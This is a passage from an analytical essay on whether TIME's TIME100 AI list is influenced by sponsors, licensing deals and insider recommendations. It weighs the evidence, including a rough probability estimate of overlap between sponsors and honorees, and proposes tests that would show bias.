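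OpenAI had fewer people on the list just after its agreement with TIME than the year before, which suggests that a deal doesn't secure places. TIME has disclosed the agreement in articles about OpenAI, and Benioff's role in its profile of Savarese. These two examples don't show that TIME discloses its business ties in every profile where it has one, and it could easily add a standard note to each of those profiles.

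TIME also has a newer source of AI revenue, an invisible version of its website that AI bots can read, according to *Time and Axios turn AI prominence into advertising revenue* (Ponsford, 2026). In that version, Sibley's memo carries sponsored material about an AI product from Amazon Web Services, whose chief executive, Matt Garman, was a Leader in 2026. The advertisement shows how hard it has become for TIME to write about AI without writing about its customers. But it is weak evidence that TIME listed Garman as a favor, because it appeared after the list came out and he had a strong claim to his place anyway.

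### How recommendations favor people who are already known

A list can favor insiders even if nobody pays for anything. TIME asks industry leaders and experts for names, and they are likely to think of former colleagues, people they have invested in and people they meet at conferences. Someone doing important work in a hospital in Lagos may never come up, even if everyone TIME asks is trying to be fair.

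The effect can reinforce itself, because honorees get to know each other and may later recommend one another. In 2024 the editors consulted people from the previous list, who had by then met at events in San Francisco and Dubai. Jacobs described the honorees as a community that TIME wanted to grow.

All four people who received TIME's Dubai awards in February 2025 have also been on the TIME100 AI list, which suggests that being known to the magazine helps, or at least that its editors keep returning to the same people. The winners were Arvind Krishna of IBM, the musician Grimes, the artist Refik Anadol and the scientist Anima Anandkumar (TIME, 2025). Grimes had been on the 2023 list. Anadol made the list six months after the awards, and Krishna and Anandkumar made it in 2026, according to Business Today's *TIME100 AI 2026* (2026). The editors may simply have admired the same work twice, and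 Krishna is already prominent as the head of IBM.

Recommendations also help well-connected professors and campaigners who have never paid TIME, and would still do so if every sponsor left. TIME could correct this bias by reporting more outside the usual circles, as it has at times, for example when it named content moderators in Nairobi. Selling places would instead benefit the companies that paid, and TIME could end it by keeping its sales staff away from the selection.

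The two can also work together. A sponsor's chief executive gets to spend an evening with TIME's editors and honorees, some of whom the editors may later ask to suggest names. Cognizant sponsored the 2024 dinner, and Kumar made the list the following year. The dinner could have helped him even if no one had promised him anything. This seems more plausible than TIME selling him a place on the list, though there is no direct evidence for either.

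TIME doesn't appear to have published an account of how it keeps its business interests separate from the selection of the list. Its press releases for the first three editions credit editors and reporters with assembling the list and name the event partners a few paragraphs later. None mentions a rule that keeps sponsors or sales staff out of the selection. Many magazines have such a rule, and TIME may well have one too.

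### Publicity and reporting

Honorees' employers use the list for their own publicity. By lunchtime on the day the 2026 list came out, the robot maker AgiBot had announced from Shanghai that its founder, Deng Taihua, was on it, and Shutterstock had announced from New York that Alessandra Sala, its senior director of AI and data science, was too. The State of AI notes that both announcements were full press releases with executive quotes and photo credits, which the companies had evidently prepared in advance.

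Salesforce's *A Global Voice in AI* still mentions Savarese's 2024 honor, next to his 2026 appointment to a United Nations scientific panel on AI. Nonprofits also publicize their members' selection. When Priya Donti made the 2025 list, Climate Change AI (2025) noted that she was its second member to be named, after Sasha Luccioni, and argued that the needs of the climate should guide how AI develops.

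None of this is improper, and it costs TIME nothing. Each announcement advertises the list, which makes next year's places more desirable and probably makes the dinner easier to sell. The publicity also gives companies a reason to promote their own people to TIME's reporters, which a company with a large communications department can do much better than a union of content moderators.

But the profiles contain too much real reporting to dismiss the list as marketing. LeCun's account of his last call with Mark Zuckerberg was news, and Josh Parker's profile included emissions figures that Nvidia is unlikely to have chosen to emphasize. The best example is the feature on OpenAI, a long and unflattering account of the company's year that TIME published despite their licensing agreement.

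Events may help pay for TIME's AI coverage. In the letter that introduced the 2026 list, Jacobs announced new AI reporters in London, Washington and San Francisco, and plans to publish the magazine's AI newsletter five days a week, compared with twice a week in TIME's newsletter advertising from August. More reporters should make it easier to find people whom the industry wouldn't recommend, but they will also depend more on the industry, which pays for the dinners.

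### What would show bias

The best test would compare companies that sponsor TIME's events with similar companies that don't, such as Cognizant with other large IT services companies and Qualcomm with other chip designers. If sponsors' executives made the list much more often over several years, especially just after their companies started paying, that would be evidence of bias. Even better evidence would come from internal records, such as emails about the selection, sponsorship contracts or the names each outside expert suggested.

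The known overlaps are too few for such a comparison. If each of the four partners in 2025 had a one-in-ten chance of having someone on the list, whether or not it paid, at least two of them would have someone on it by luck about 5% of the time, so the overlap would look suspicious. A one-in-four chance may be fairer for companies that care enough about AI to sponsor a dinner on it, and that raises the figure to 26%. Nobody knows which chance is closer to the truth. The calculation also uses 2025, the year with the most overlap, which makes the result look more unusual than it is.

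The names still missing from the 2025 and 2026 lists could also change the count, since they could include someone from General Catalyst or Deloitte. Even complete lists would not allow a fair comparison on their own, because a company that sponsors an AI dinner has usually decided that AI is central to its future, which alone makes its chief executive more likely to be noticed. The comparison would also need rivals that are just as committed to AI but have never paid TIME, and there may not be many.
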